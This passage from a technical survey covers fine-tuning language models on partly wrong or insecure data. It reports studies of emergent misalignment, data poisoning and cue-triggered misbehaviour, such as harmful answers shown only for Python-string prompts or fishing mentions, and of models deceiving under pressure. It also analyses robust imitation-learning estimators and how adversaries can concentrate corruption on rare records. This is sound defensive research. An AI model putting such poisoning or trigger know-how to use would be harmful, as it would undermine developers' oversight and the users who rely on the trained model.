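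The fine-tuned models did give fewer excellent answers. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 89 excellent answers in finance, 92 in health and 78 in law, and with 10% obviously wrong data the counts were 16, 42 and 9. Most of the other answers were still good. But the counts were similar with 25% wrong data (14, 44 and 5), so the wrong examples probably weren't the main cause. The cause may have been fine-tuning itself or the style of the training answers. Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o as their "100% correct" case, so there is no model fine-tuned on clean data to compare against.

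At intermediate shares of the data, subtle errors did less visible damage than obvious ones. When half the examples were subtly wrong, none of the answers in finance, health or law were poor or dangerous. At 75%, the rates were 6% in finance, 22% in health and 10% in law, well below those for obvious errors. At 90%, they were between 67% and 85%. The grader may have overlooked some subtle mistakes.

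The sharp rise above 50% resembles the behaviour of a policy that takes the most common action. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most likely next token. Such a test misses any increase in a wrong answer's probability that still leaves it less likely than the right answer.

### Bad behaviour that spreads beyond the task

Wrong examples can also change what a model does on unrelated subjects. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

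Ouyang and colleagues found harmful answers to general questions only when most of the training data was wrong. When 90% of the data contained obvious errors, 22.5% of the finance model's answers and 29.7% of the law model's were harmful. With the same share of subtle errors, the rates were 38.9% and 46.5%. All four rates were below 10% when 75% of the data was wrong, and zero when 50% or less was. The code models gave no harmful answers at any share of wrong data. The paper's health table repeats the finance table, including the row labels, so the paper has no usable figures for health.

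Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found lower thresholds in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using the same model and number of examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of code answers were insecure. A feature of the model's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the model still passed every behavioural test. They warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, since earlier poisoning research had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

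The threshold can almost disappear if the test resembles the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%, and some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, and fish became a trigger without anyone planting it. The model answered general questions normally but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip.

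Wang and colleagues removed almost all the measured misalignment by further training on about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair models trained on insecure code with up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, and still found misalignment when the questions contained code-like cues.

The lowest figure comes from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which added bad medical answers to a general instruction-following dataset. With 1% bad data (about 100 answers), the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell 25% below its original level, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell 8%. The test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Such models often do this even without bad data, so a small shift may change many answers. By contrast, they almost never give malicious answers to ordinary questions before training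 on bad data.

Hu and colleagues put Llama's threshold at around 30% bad data on a separate test of deception, but the evidence is thin. The deception rate was 25.7% with clean data, 30.6% with 30% bad data and 26.7% with 50%. These percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase at 30% is about nine answers.

### Why the thresholds differ

Random errors harm imitation much less than consistent ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 4,618 worked solutions to maths problems, which raised its average accuracy on four tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they replaced half the digits in the solutions with random ones, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 64.2%. It was 62.0% with 70% of the digits replaced and 2.7% with all of them replaced.

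The collapse may have come so late because the right digit remained the most common one. With 70% of the digits replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because some replacements are right by chance, while each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time. The right digit stops being the most common only when every digit is random. If the 70% had all been wrong in the same way, for instance one too high, the wrong digit would have appeared 70% of the time and the right one only 30%. The same principle may help explain why random noise in 30% of the records did so little harm to behaviour cloning in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

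Li and colleagues also found that the order of the reasoning mattered more than the correctness of its details. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower when the model trained only on solutions with wrong final answers, and most of that drop came from three problems on a single 30-question exam. Shuffling two thirds of the reasoning steps lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, nearly the whole benefit of fine-tuning. Inserting stray steps at the same rate left the model less accurate than before it was fine-tuned.

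The good examples in a set matter as well as the bad ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set alone, about 295 examples, produced the same effect. Wang and colleagues' 5% mixture had about the same number of wrong health answers, along with 5,700 correct ones, and they saw no misalignment in the model's answers. The two experiments used different models and subjects, but the comparison suggests that the correct examples prevented the misalignment.

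*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. When all the training examples share a theme, fine-tuning shifts the model's internal activity in a constant direction, even on unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data removes most of this shift. To fit a mixture, a model has to distinguish the bad examples from the others, which could also explain why Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment tied to particular cues.

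Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. Paulo and colleagues estimated the influence of each one and trained models on different selections. The most influential 5% produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential. Two logs with the same share of bad records can therefore do very different amounts of harm, even if all the bad records come from the same source.

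The evidence on subtle errors is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that training only on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training only on obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because their scoring excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those. Ouyang and colleagues found the same ordering when 90% of the data was wrong but the opposite at 75%, and suggest that adding correct examples reduces the effect of subtle errors faster than that of obvious ones.

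Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. They tested eight models and 13 training sets with a common method, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed. Temperature could matter too, because Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, which reveals unlikely answers that the temperature-0 tests of Ouyang and colleagues would miss.

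Model size and length of training also affect the result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code, and repeated the experiment with a second random seed. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one. Training on bad medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test questions, misaligned all 12. Paulo and colleagues also found that bad advice misaligned every model they tested, including some with only 1 billion parameters.

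With insecure code, the misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training beforehand and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two consistently affected models, the last safe point came after about 1,000 examples. Early stopping worked less well with medical advice. Misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task learning on average, and stopping before it always meant losing more than 10% of that learning.

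The models in these experiments were trained only on bad examples, so the results don't show what share of bad examples a model can tolerate. In the coding experiments, the task itself was also to write insecure code. If a developer unknowingly trained on such data and stopped early enough, the model would do no worse on general questions than one trained on secure code, but it would have learned most of the insecure coding.

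## Robust estimators for corrupted demonstrations

Removing bad demonstrations from a log requires knowing which ones are bad. A robust estimator requires less information, sometimes only an upper limit on the contamination share ε, because it restricts how far a small group of records can move the policy. But good records from rare or hard situations often look like bad ones, so most of these methods discard some good records too.

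### Following the median batch

Robust Behaviour Cloning, the median-of-means method of Liu and colleagues, shuffles the records into equal batches of at most 1/(3ε) records and computes the average log loss of each batch. It adjusts the policy to fit the batch with the median loss, then reshuffles the records and repeats.

Suppose a log has 6,000 records, 300 of them (5%) bad. The rule allows b = 6, which gives 1,000 batches. The bad records can spoil at most 300 batches, leaving at least 700 clean. A random shuffle would spoil about 265, because some bad records would land in the same batch. The median loss is roughly the 500th-lowest. If 300 batches were spoiled and all had enormous losses, the median would be the 500th-lowest of the 700 clean losses, and if they all had tiny losses, it would be the 200th-lowest. The median therefore has clean batches on both sides of it, whatever the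 bad records contain. With b = 20, this protection would be lost, because there would be only 300 batches and the bad records could spoil every one.

The full method ranks the batches by a comparison with a rival policy, π′. If ℓ_j(π) is the average loss of policy π on batch j, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over π′ of median over j of [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)].

Training adjusts the rival to fit the median batch better than the policy does, and adjusts the policy to reduce the rival's lead. Liu and colleagues chose this form mainly because it is easier to analyse. It also helps in practice because a batch of difficult situations raises the loss of both policies, and much of that increase cancels out. The ρ-estimator also compares policies in pairs, but Liu and colleagues' method needs little enough compute to work with neural networks, with the policy and rival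 taking small training steps in turn.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared distance between the learned policy and the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. They measure distance by total variation, which is 0 when two policies have the same action probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same action. The bound holds with high probability and is of order log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ sets the chance of failure, N is the number of records and τ is the final value of the min-max objective. They say one part of τ is of order 1/b, which is proportional to ε when b is as large as the rule allows, and another part reflects how far the optimiser fell short of the best solution.

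The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data and shrinks as the log grows, but the part of τ due to corruption does not shrink. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 6,000 records, the first term is about 0.003, while ε is 0.05. Ignoring constants, collecting more data with the same contamination share would barely improve the guarantee.

The proof assumes that the set of candidates is finite and contains the expert's policy, and the learner needs a good estimate of ε to choose b. It also assumes that the genuine records come from states the expert would visit. This assumption suits a log that someone edited after collection, but not one in which the driver really swerved, because every later state in that drive changes too. The exponential data requirement in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* applies to this second case. One of the paper's experiments trained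 a model to add 31 numbers step by step, and ordinary cloning learned nothing useful from an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first mistake.

Robust Behaviour Cloning allows any corruption level ε below one half, but its batch rule, b ≤ 1/(3ε), can't be met once ε exceeds one third, because a batch must contain at least one record. Batches become tiny well before that. The rule gives b = 3 at 10% contamination and b = 1 at 20%, where the median batch is a single record. A bound with a term of order 1/b then guarantees almost nothing, since the squared distance can never exceed 1.

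The guarantee on return is weaker still. It multiplies the square root of the earlier bound by the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. With an effective horizon of 500 and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the policy can't lose more than 500 in total. Ignoring constants, the bound improves on that limit only if log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ is less than four in a million.

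An average over states can also hide complete failure in a rare one. Suppose that 24 of the 6,000 records (0.4%) show the level crossing, and that two policies differ only in that one brakes there and the other accelerates. The average squared distance between them is at most 0.004. Comparing their losses on the median batch doesn't distinguish them either, even if the log is clean. At most 24 of the 1,000 batches contain a record of the crossing, so the two policies have equal losses on at least 976 batches, and the median difference is zero. The final value of the objective can therefore be zero for a policy that accelerates at every crossing, although Liu and colleagues write that a small value certifies an accurate policy. The certificate is only safe if the part of order 1/b is added to the computed value.

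The expert's own less common actions can disappear in the same way. If the expert brakes 90% of the time and coasts 10% in a log of a single state, about 53% of batches of six records would show only braking, so the median favours a policy that always brakes. This is harmful if the expert had a reason to vary, but not if coasting was a mistake.

In experiments, the method did much better than the theorem guarantees. With 60,000 records of the simulated hopping robot, its performance stayed close to the expert's as Liu and colleagues raised the corrupted share from zero to 20%. The results were similar for three other simulated robots. The method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's level as ordinary cloning did with clean data. The practical algorithm reshuffles the batches and does not solve the min-max problem exactly, so rare records can still influence it by chance.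 Liu and colleagues chose which records to corrupt at random, so their results don't show what happens when an adversary concentrates the false records at one crossing. They also don't give the batch size, which under their rule should have been a single record at 20% corruption.

### Dropping or discounting records that fit badly

Another approach is to remove the records that the policy fits worst. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, fit a model to all the data, keep a fixed share of the examples with the smallest losses, fit the model again to those, and repeat. In the earlier example of a gentle bend, the one false record misses the first fit by about 100 times as much as the others do. Dropping the worst 1% of records removes it, and the second fit is exactly 2°. (The Huber loss, which some offline reinforcement learning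 algorithms use, keeps such a record but limits its pull.)

The best possible trimmed fit has a breakdown point of one half in linear regression, but it is hard to compute. Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round of their step-by-step version at least halves the distance to the true model, until ordinary noise prevents further progress. The proof covers linear models whose outputs may be false but whose inputs are genuine. It requires the share of clean data to be above a certain threshold, and the share of data kept to be smaller than the share that is clean.

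This last condition means that trimming always discards some genuine records, usually from rare or difficult situations. Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 records in the driving log are bad and the learner keeps 95%. It drops 25,000 records, of which at least 20,000 are genuine. These could easily include all 4,000 records of drivers braking for pedestrians. If they do, the next policy is trained without any examples of braking for a pedestrian, so it fits those records badly and the learner drops them again.

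Deep networks can eventually fit bad examples as well as good ones, so trimming has to start early. Shen and Sanghavi found that, early in training, image classifiers were more accurate on clean examples than on mislabelled ones, even when 40% of the labels were wrong in a systematic way. Rare genuine examples probably also take longer to learn, so they would be hard to tell from errors at that stage.

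A less drastic option is to give badly fitting records less weight. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) retrains the policy repeatedly, each time multiplying each record's loss by the probability that the previous version of the policy gave to the recorded action. If 60% of the records in a state show braking and 40% show accelerating, the first policy brakes with probability 60%. The next three rounds raise this to 69%, 77% and 84%, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%.

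*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) applies almost the same rule to language models. Its method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, weights each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that this eventually puts all the probability on the most common answer in the data, provided the model initially gave that answer some probability. The weighting therefore removes errors that are in the minority in their context, but makes the policy worse where false records are in the majority. If 55% of the records at a crossing show accelerating, a policy that samples its actions would accelerate there 55% of the time after ordinary cloning, but almost always after many rounds of weighting.

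Liu and colleagues raise a similar objection to Sasaki and Yamashina's method. An outlier with a large weight in one round gains more influence in the next, while an informative genuine record with a high loss is given less weight. *On the Generalization of SFT* acknowledges the second problem and warns that its method may not suit hard examples or subjects rare in the training data.

Whether it helps to give improbable tokens less weight depends on what the model knew before fine-tuning. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on worked maths solutions that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Dropping every token to which the model gave a probability below 20% raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths tests from 22.7% to 38.2%. Before training, such models already gave the tokens in the solutions an average probability of around 80%. The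 average was about 1% on puzzles that involve reading large letters drawn with text characters, and there ordinary log loss worked better than weighting by probability. A 20% cut-off would have discarded most of the correct tokens. In medical reasoning, the average was about 50% and the choice of loss made little difference.

Newer rules are meant to distinguish errors from unfamiliar material. *PriFT* (2026) describes one that keeps the weights of improbable tokens from falling to zero, and another that reduces a token's weight only where the model's predictions are confident. The second rule lets the model learn from surprising tokens when its predictions are uncertain, but it also makes the model's confident mistakes harder to correct.

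### Knowing who recorded what

Labels that identify the contributors can make the median method much stronger. In the earlier example, two of the 20 cars are hostile and contamination is 10%, so random batches can contain only three records each. If the learner treats each car's records as one batch, only two of the 20 batches are bad, and the median still lies among the honest cars. If every car uses the level crossing, each batch now contains about 100 records of it, and a policy that accelerates there would fit nearly all the honest batches worse. A related method trains a policy on each batch and lets the policies vote. The drawback of batching by car is that the learner can miss behavior that only a few contributors demonstrate. If only three honest cars ever drove on ice, the median car's records contain no examples of how to do it.

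Identity labels also make it possible to estimate each demonstrator's skill. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) assume that each demonstrator follows the best policy with some probability, called their expertise, and otherwise acts at random. They fit the policy and everyone's expertise together by maximum likelihood. Demonstrators whose actions a common policy can predict get high expertise estimates, and their records influence that policy more.

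In one test, nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted at random 99% of the time, and the tenth followed a trained policy 99% of the time. On an obstacle-avoidance task, the method earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cloning. About 89% of the actions were random, but they were spread across all the options. With seven possible actions, the right one would still make up about 24% of the records and each wrong one 13%.

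The gains were smaller with human data. On robomimic's Square task, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for a cloned policy with memory. When the log included all the operators, both succeeded 78% of the time.

One overall score per person can hide useful skills, so Beliaev and colleagues also tested a version that lets expertise vary by state. Each of three demonstrators was an expert at one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, the policy scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94, so the extra flexibility slightly reduced performance. In a difficult state where even good operators act inconsistently, the method will estimate low expertise for all of them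 and learn little from their correct actions.

It is also vulnerable to consistent errors, because it models every mistake as random. A hostile demonstrator who always does the same wrong thing is easy to predict, and could receive a high score. *Imitating the Imperfect* tested the method on logs whose bad records came from a partly trained policy, which makes the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly. The method's returns were mostly close to those of ordinary cloning, and sometimes lower.

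### Using a small trusted set

If the learner has a few trusted demonstrations, it can train a classifier to distinguish them from the rest of the log, then give more weight to records that look like the trusted ones. This doesn't require an honest majority or knowledge of ε.

The trusted and unchecked sets usually differ greatly in size, since unchecked demonstrations are much easier to collect. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that the classifier then tends to learn a biased boundary. Suppose there are 100 trusted records and 10,000 unchecked ones, of which 1,000 are equally good. Only 100 of the 1,100 good records have the "trusted" label, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would give a good record a 9% chance of having that label. A classifier that called every record unchecked would be right 99% of the time. Small estimation errors can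 therefore change the weights a lot.

Weighting demonstrations by their similarity to trusted ones reduces the influence of correct demonstrations that differ from them. A log might contain many competent drives that take a different route from the expert's, and *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that similarity weighting would waste nearly all of them. It proposes weighting each action by whether it improves on what the current policy would do. A competent drive on another route can then keep its influence as long as its actions are better than the policy's.

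A pretrained model can provide the outside judgement instead. *TOPReward* (2026) uses one to score a robot's progress throughout a demonstration, and gives more weight to the steps that make progress. Policies trained this way on 50 demonstrations per task beat ordinary cloning on all six real tasks, with ten trials per task. The demonstrations may have been noisy, but they were not deliberately corrupted. This kind of weighting could undervalue correct steps that don't look like progress, such as putting an object down to get a better grip.

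### When most of the data is bad

A majority of false records does much less harm if those records disagree with one another. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that action remains the most common there as long as ε is below 1/(1 + q), where q is the largest share of the state's false records that agree on any one wrong action. If all the false records agree, q is 1 and the limit is 50%. If they are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, as with the random digits in the maths solutions, the limit is 90%. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* uses a condition of this kind to prove that a learner can recover the expert's policy without knowing the noise, although its algorithm has to consult the noisy expert in the states the learner visits.

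Methods that assume most demonstrations are good can perform worse than ordinary cloning when that assumption fails. The method in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2021) trains a classifier partly on its own predictions of which demonstrations are good, and continues learning in the environment. *Imitating the Imperfect* tested this method on a simulated four-legged robot, where it achieved a return of 102 when half the records were bad and 2 when 90% were. Ordinary cloning achieved 1,342 and 1,473. The result varies by task, as the method beat ordinary cloning on a two-legged walker. The failures likely occur because early mistakes in the predictions become training labels and reinforce themselves.

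If the false records agree with each other and make up at least half of the data, no method can identify the truth from the log alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that a learner can still return a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. This is called list-decodable learning. Bad records that differ greatly from the genuine ones form separate groups, and those that resemble them do little damage. The list can be short because, if a share α of the data is genuine, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If α is 10%, for example, there are at most ten candidates for the genuine group.

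The answers on the list may not be very accurate. For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data. At α = 10%, that is about three times the spread. Their results cover only problems with convex losses, which rules out most neural networks. The list may also omit a genuine group that makes up less than the assumed α of the data, so a correct but rare way of driving can still be lost.

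A few trusted examples are enough to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and estimate that choosing among m answers takes a number of verified examples proportional to log m. If the log contains two candidate actions at each of 20 crossings, there are about a million possible policies, but 20 trusted demonstrations can identify the right one, though only if they cover all 20 crossings. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen from them was inaccurate too, and studies when more accurate lists are possible.

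*Imitating the Imperfect* uses contributor labels to reduce the list to two. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, and trains a classifier to predict who produced each record. For example, two drivers might supply the same number of records, with 90% of the first driver's being good and 10% of the second's. A good record then comes from the first driver 90% of the time, and a bad one from the second driver 90% of the time. The classifier can therefore separate the two kinds of behaviour but can't identify which is good, so an expert checks a few records to find out. The experimenters used five, though one worked about as well.

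The method depends more on differences between the demonstrators than on their average quality. When the share of good records ranged from 10% to 90% across six demonstrators, it classified at least 99.9% of the records correctly before any further interaction with the environment. When the range was only 5% to 15%, between 43% and 79% of the records it labelled good were actually good, depending on the task. That is much better than the 10% in the original log, but a policy cloned from those records would still learn from many bad ones. Further learning in the environment raised the figure to between 88% and 99.9%. If all the demonstrators had the same proportion of good records, knowing who produced a record would not help classify it. And because the model allows only one kind of good behaviour, it may label a correct but unusual action as bad if it comes mostly from the weaker demonstrators.

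## Limits on learning from corrupted rewards and transitions

An offline reinforcement learning algorithm can use recorded rewards to identify which actions turned out well, so it doesn't need to know which demonstrators were competent. But it has to estimate the value of every action it might take, and an adversary can falsify the rewards and next states used for the estimate with the least data. Zhang and colleagues proved that some loss is therefore unavoidable, and that it grows with the number of quantities to estimate. They also proved that, when the log covers only part of the problem, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted logs without knowing how much corruption to allow for.

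### Attacking the estimate with the least data

Both results concern linear decision processes, in which every state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, called its features. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, but the learner doesn't know the weights. In the simplest example, a table of S states and A actions, each pair has a feature of its own, so d is SA and a record of one pair contains no information about the others.

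In a tabular setting with S states and A actions, at least one state-action pair must account for no more than 1/(SA) of the log. If a log of 500,000 records covers 100 pairs equally, each pair has 5,000 records. At ε = 0.5%, the adversary can replace 2,500 records, which is half the records for any one pair. In general, when coverage is even, an adversary who concentrates all the corruption on one pair can raise that pair's corrupted share from ε to dε, where d = SA. If coverage is uneven, the rarest pair has fewer records and is even easier to corrupt.

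The proof uses two worlds that can produce the same log. All rewards are 0 or 1, and only two pairs matter, X and Y. In both worlds, X's reward is 1 a quarter of the time. Y's reward is always 0 in the first world. In the second, it is 1 half the time, but the adversary has changed all of Y's recorded 1s to 0s, which takes about 2,500 changes. The recorded rewards therefore average 0.25 for X and 0 for Y in both worlds. If the learner chooses X, it loses 0.25 per step in the second world, and if it chooses Y, it loses 0.25 per step in the first. Choosing between them with equal probability loses 0.125 per step in both, and no other rule has a better worst case.

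The loss also grows with the horizon H, because the policy in this construction passes through a few states to reach X or Y and then repeats the same action until the episode ends. Over 500 steps, the learner loses about 62 units of reward in at least one of the worlds. The best possible return is about 125 in the first world and 250 in the second, so corrupting 0.5% of the log makes the learner lose at least a quarter of the best possible return. The attack doesn't always work, since Y may by chance have produced more rewards in the log than the adversary can hide, but it succeeds with probability at least one quarter.

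Zhang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order dHε on every linear decision process. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed H, and the bound reaches that maximum when d is about 1/ε. At 1% contamination, this is only about 100 dimensions.

This result holds even for a fairly weak adversary that only falsifies rewards and plans the attack before seeing the log, provided it knows how often each state-action pair will appear. The learner gains nothing by choosing in advance how often to log each pair, because even equal logging gives each pair only 1/(SA) of the data.

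Knowing the amount of corruption doesn't help either. Ye and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order dζ/n for a learner that knows ζ, the sum of the sizes of the errors, where n is the number of episodes. In their setting, an action's value can differ from one step of the episode to the next, so an adversary can target a single step. If 1,000 drives cover 20 pairs equally at that step, each pair has 50 records. A ζ of 50 is then enough to change all 50 rewards for one pair by a full unit, which corrupts 0.01% of the log. At that ζ, the bound is of the same order as the whole return, which they scale to at most 1.

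Cloning is also vulnerable in rare states, but the earlier bound for a policy that takes the most common action, 2εH², doesn't depend on the dimension d. If the log comes from the expert, a state with few records is one the expert seldom visits, so an error there does limited damage until it leads to other errors. A policy trained to maximize reward, however, may steer toward a rare state where false records show high rewards, and then stay there. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether imitation learning in general can avoid the growth with dimension.

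### Why robust averages don't have this problem

Estimating an average from corrupted data is easier in this respect. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) considers N points, each a list of d numbers, where an adversary has replaced a share ε of the points. If the genuine points follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order ε + √(d/N). With enough data, the second term becomes negligible, leaving an error of order ε in any dimension.

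Many simple robust methods have larger errors than the best ones. Taking the median of each coordinate separately, for example, can leave an error of order ε√d even with unlimited data. With 1% contamination and 10,000 dimensions, that is about 1, compared with 0.01 for the best methods. For decades, the known methods with the best error took time exponential in d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't depend on the dimension, for several families of distributions.

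These algorithms use the fact that bad points can't move the average far without increasing the variance. To shift the average by 0.5, 1% of the points must lie about 50 units away in that direction, which adds about 25 to a variance that should be 1. An algorithm can therefore look for directions with too much variance and remove or down-weight the points that cause it. If the variance is known only to be at most σ², the unavoidable error is of order σ√ε, which is larger but still doesn't depend on d.

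The amount of data required does depend on the dimension d. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out that error guarantees of order ε assume about d/ε² points, and that with fewer, even the average of the clean points is off by more than ε. With 10,000 dimensions and 1% contamination (ε = 0.01), the guarantees assume about 100 million points.

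In the averaging problem, each point has a value in every coordinate, so an adversary who replaces 1% of the points corrupts 1% of the evidence on each coordinate. Reinforcement learning differs because each record in a table is evidence about only one state-action pair, and 1% of the records may be all the evidence on that pair. Zhang and colleagues describe this as many separate estimation tasks whose data arrive mixed together.

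### Not knowing whether the log is corrupt

Their second result follows from an example with one state and two actions. Action 1 appears in p = 2% of the 500,000 records and has an average reward of 0.75. Action 2 appears in the rest and has an average reward of 0.50. All rewards are again 0 or 1.

If the log is clean, action 1 is better. But at ε = 1%, the same log could also arise if action 1's true average reward were 0.25. In that case, 2,500 of action 1's 10,000 records would originally have shown a reward of 1 and 7,500 a reward of 0. The adversary could use its whole budget to change 5,000 of the 0s to 1s, producing the observed average of 0.75.

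A learner that does well on clean logs has to choose action 1, so it loses 0.25 in the corrupted world, where action 2 is better. A cautious learner that chooses action 2 loses 0.25 in the clean world instead. More data doesn't help either learner if the adversary's budget grows in proportion to the log.

The loss is larger when action 1 is rarer. If action 1 makes up only 1% of the log and every record of it shows a reward of 1, all of those records may be false and the action's true average reward may be 0. A learner that trusts them loses 0.5. The same is true at ε = 0.01%, where action 1 has only 50 records. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any ε up to one half, a learner whose loss on clean logs shrinks to zero will, in some corrupted world, lose at least 0.5 with probability at least one quarter. So without full coverage, no method can adapt to an unknown ε.

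A learner told that ε is 1% still can't tell which world it is in, but it can calculate that the adversary may have raised action 1's average by as much as 0.5 and action 2's by only about 0.01. The lowest plausible values are 0.25 and 0.49, so a pessimistic learner chooses action 2. This is wrong if the log is clean, but it is consistent with the kind of guarantee that pessimism offers, which is a small loss relative only to policies that the log covers well. The learner must therefore do about as well as action 2, which has 98% of the data, but may do much worse than action 1, which has only 2%.

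If the assumed ε is too low, a few false records can make a rare action look attractive, and if it is too high, the learner rejects rare actions that really are good. The learner can't resolve this tradeoff from the log, because the theorem applies even when the learner knows how many records the adversary would change and is unsure only whether the attack took place.

A learner that can try the actions itself avoids the problem in this example. If it tries each equally often, half of the new records are about action 1, so an adversary who corrupts 1% of all the new records can move action 1's average by at most 0.02, far too little to make 0.25 look like 0.75. The learner benefits from being able to choose what data to collect based on the log, because it can then test an action that looks good but has few records.

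Longer problems are harder because the learner must first reach the states it needs to test. Zhang and colleagues cite an online method that tolerates an unknown constant share of corruption, but only if it has a second policy that already explores well. Without such a policy, the best method they knew of in 2021 tolerated a share of only about 1/√T over T episodes, or 0.1% for a million episodes.

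Online learners can also guess an upper limit on the total corruption, as *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) does. The guarantee becomes trivial if the guess is too low. Otherwise, the total loss includes a term proportional to the guess. A guess of about √T adds little to the average loss per episode when T is large, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who keeps corrupting 1% of the data.

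### What full coverage guarantees

Not knowing ε is no longer a problem if the log covers everything well enough. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage by ξ, the weight of the feature-space direction on which the log has the least data. In the tabular case, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the log. With d pairs, ξ can't exceed 1/d, so its maximum for 100 pairs is 1%, reached when all pairs are logged equally often.

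With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm's loss is at most a constant, which depends on δ and H, times

√((σ + H)²H³·poly(d)/(ξ²N)) + (σ + H)H²ε/ξ.

Here N is the number of records, σ measures the random noise in the rewards, and poly(d) is some power of d. The first term shrinks as the log grows, but the second doesn't contain N. At 0.1% contamination, the second term is the same for a log of five billion records as for a log of 500,000.

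The guarantee can be informative only if ε is below ξ. Otherwise, the adversary can replace all the data on the least-covered direction and make the estimate there arbitrarily wrong, even if the learner uses a robust estimator. With 100 equally logged state-action pairs, the adversary can do this by corrupting 1% of the log. If the rarest pair makes up only 0.01% of a log of 500,000 records, corrupting 50 records is enough.

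The algorithm needs no estimate of ε or ξ if its regression method needs none. This is consistent with the two-action example, where ξ is 2% and the ratio ε/ξ is 0.5. A learner that treats the log as uncorrupted loses 0.25 there, which is within the guarantee's bound. Even with full coverage, the learner can't determine which world it is in, but coverage limits how much it can lose by choosing wrongly.

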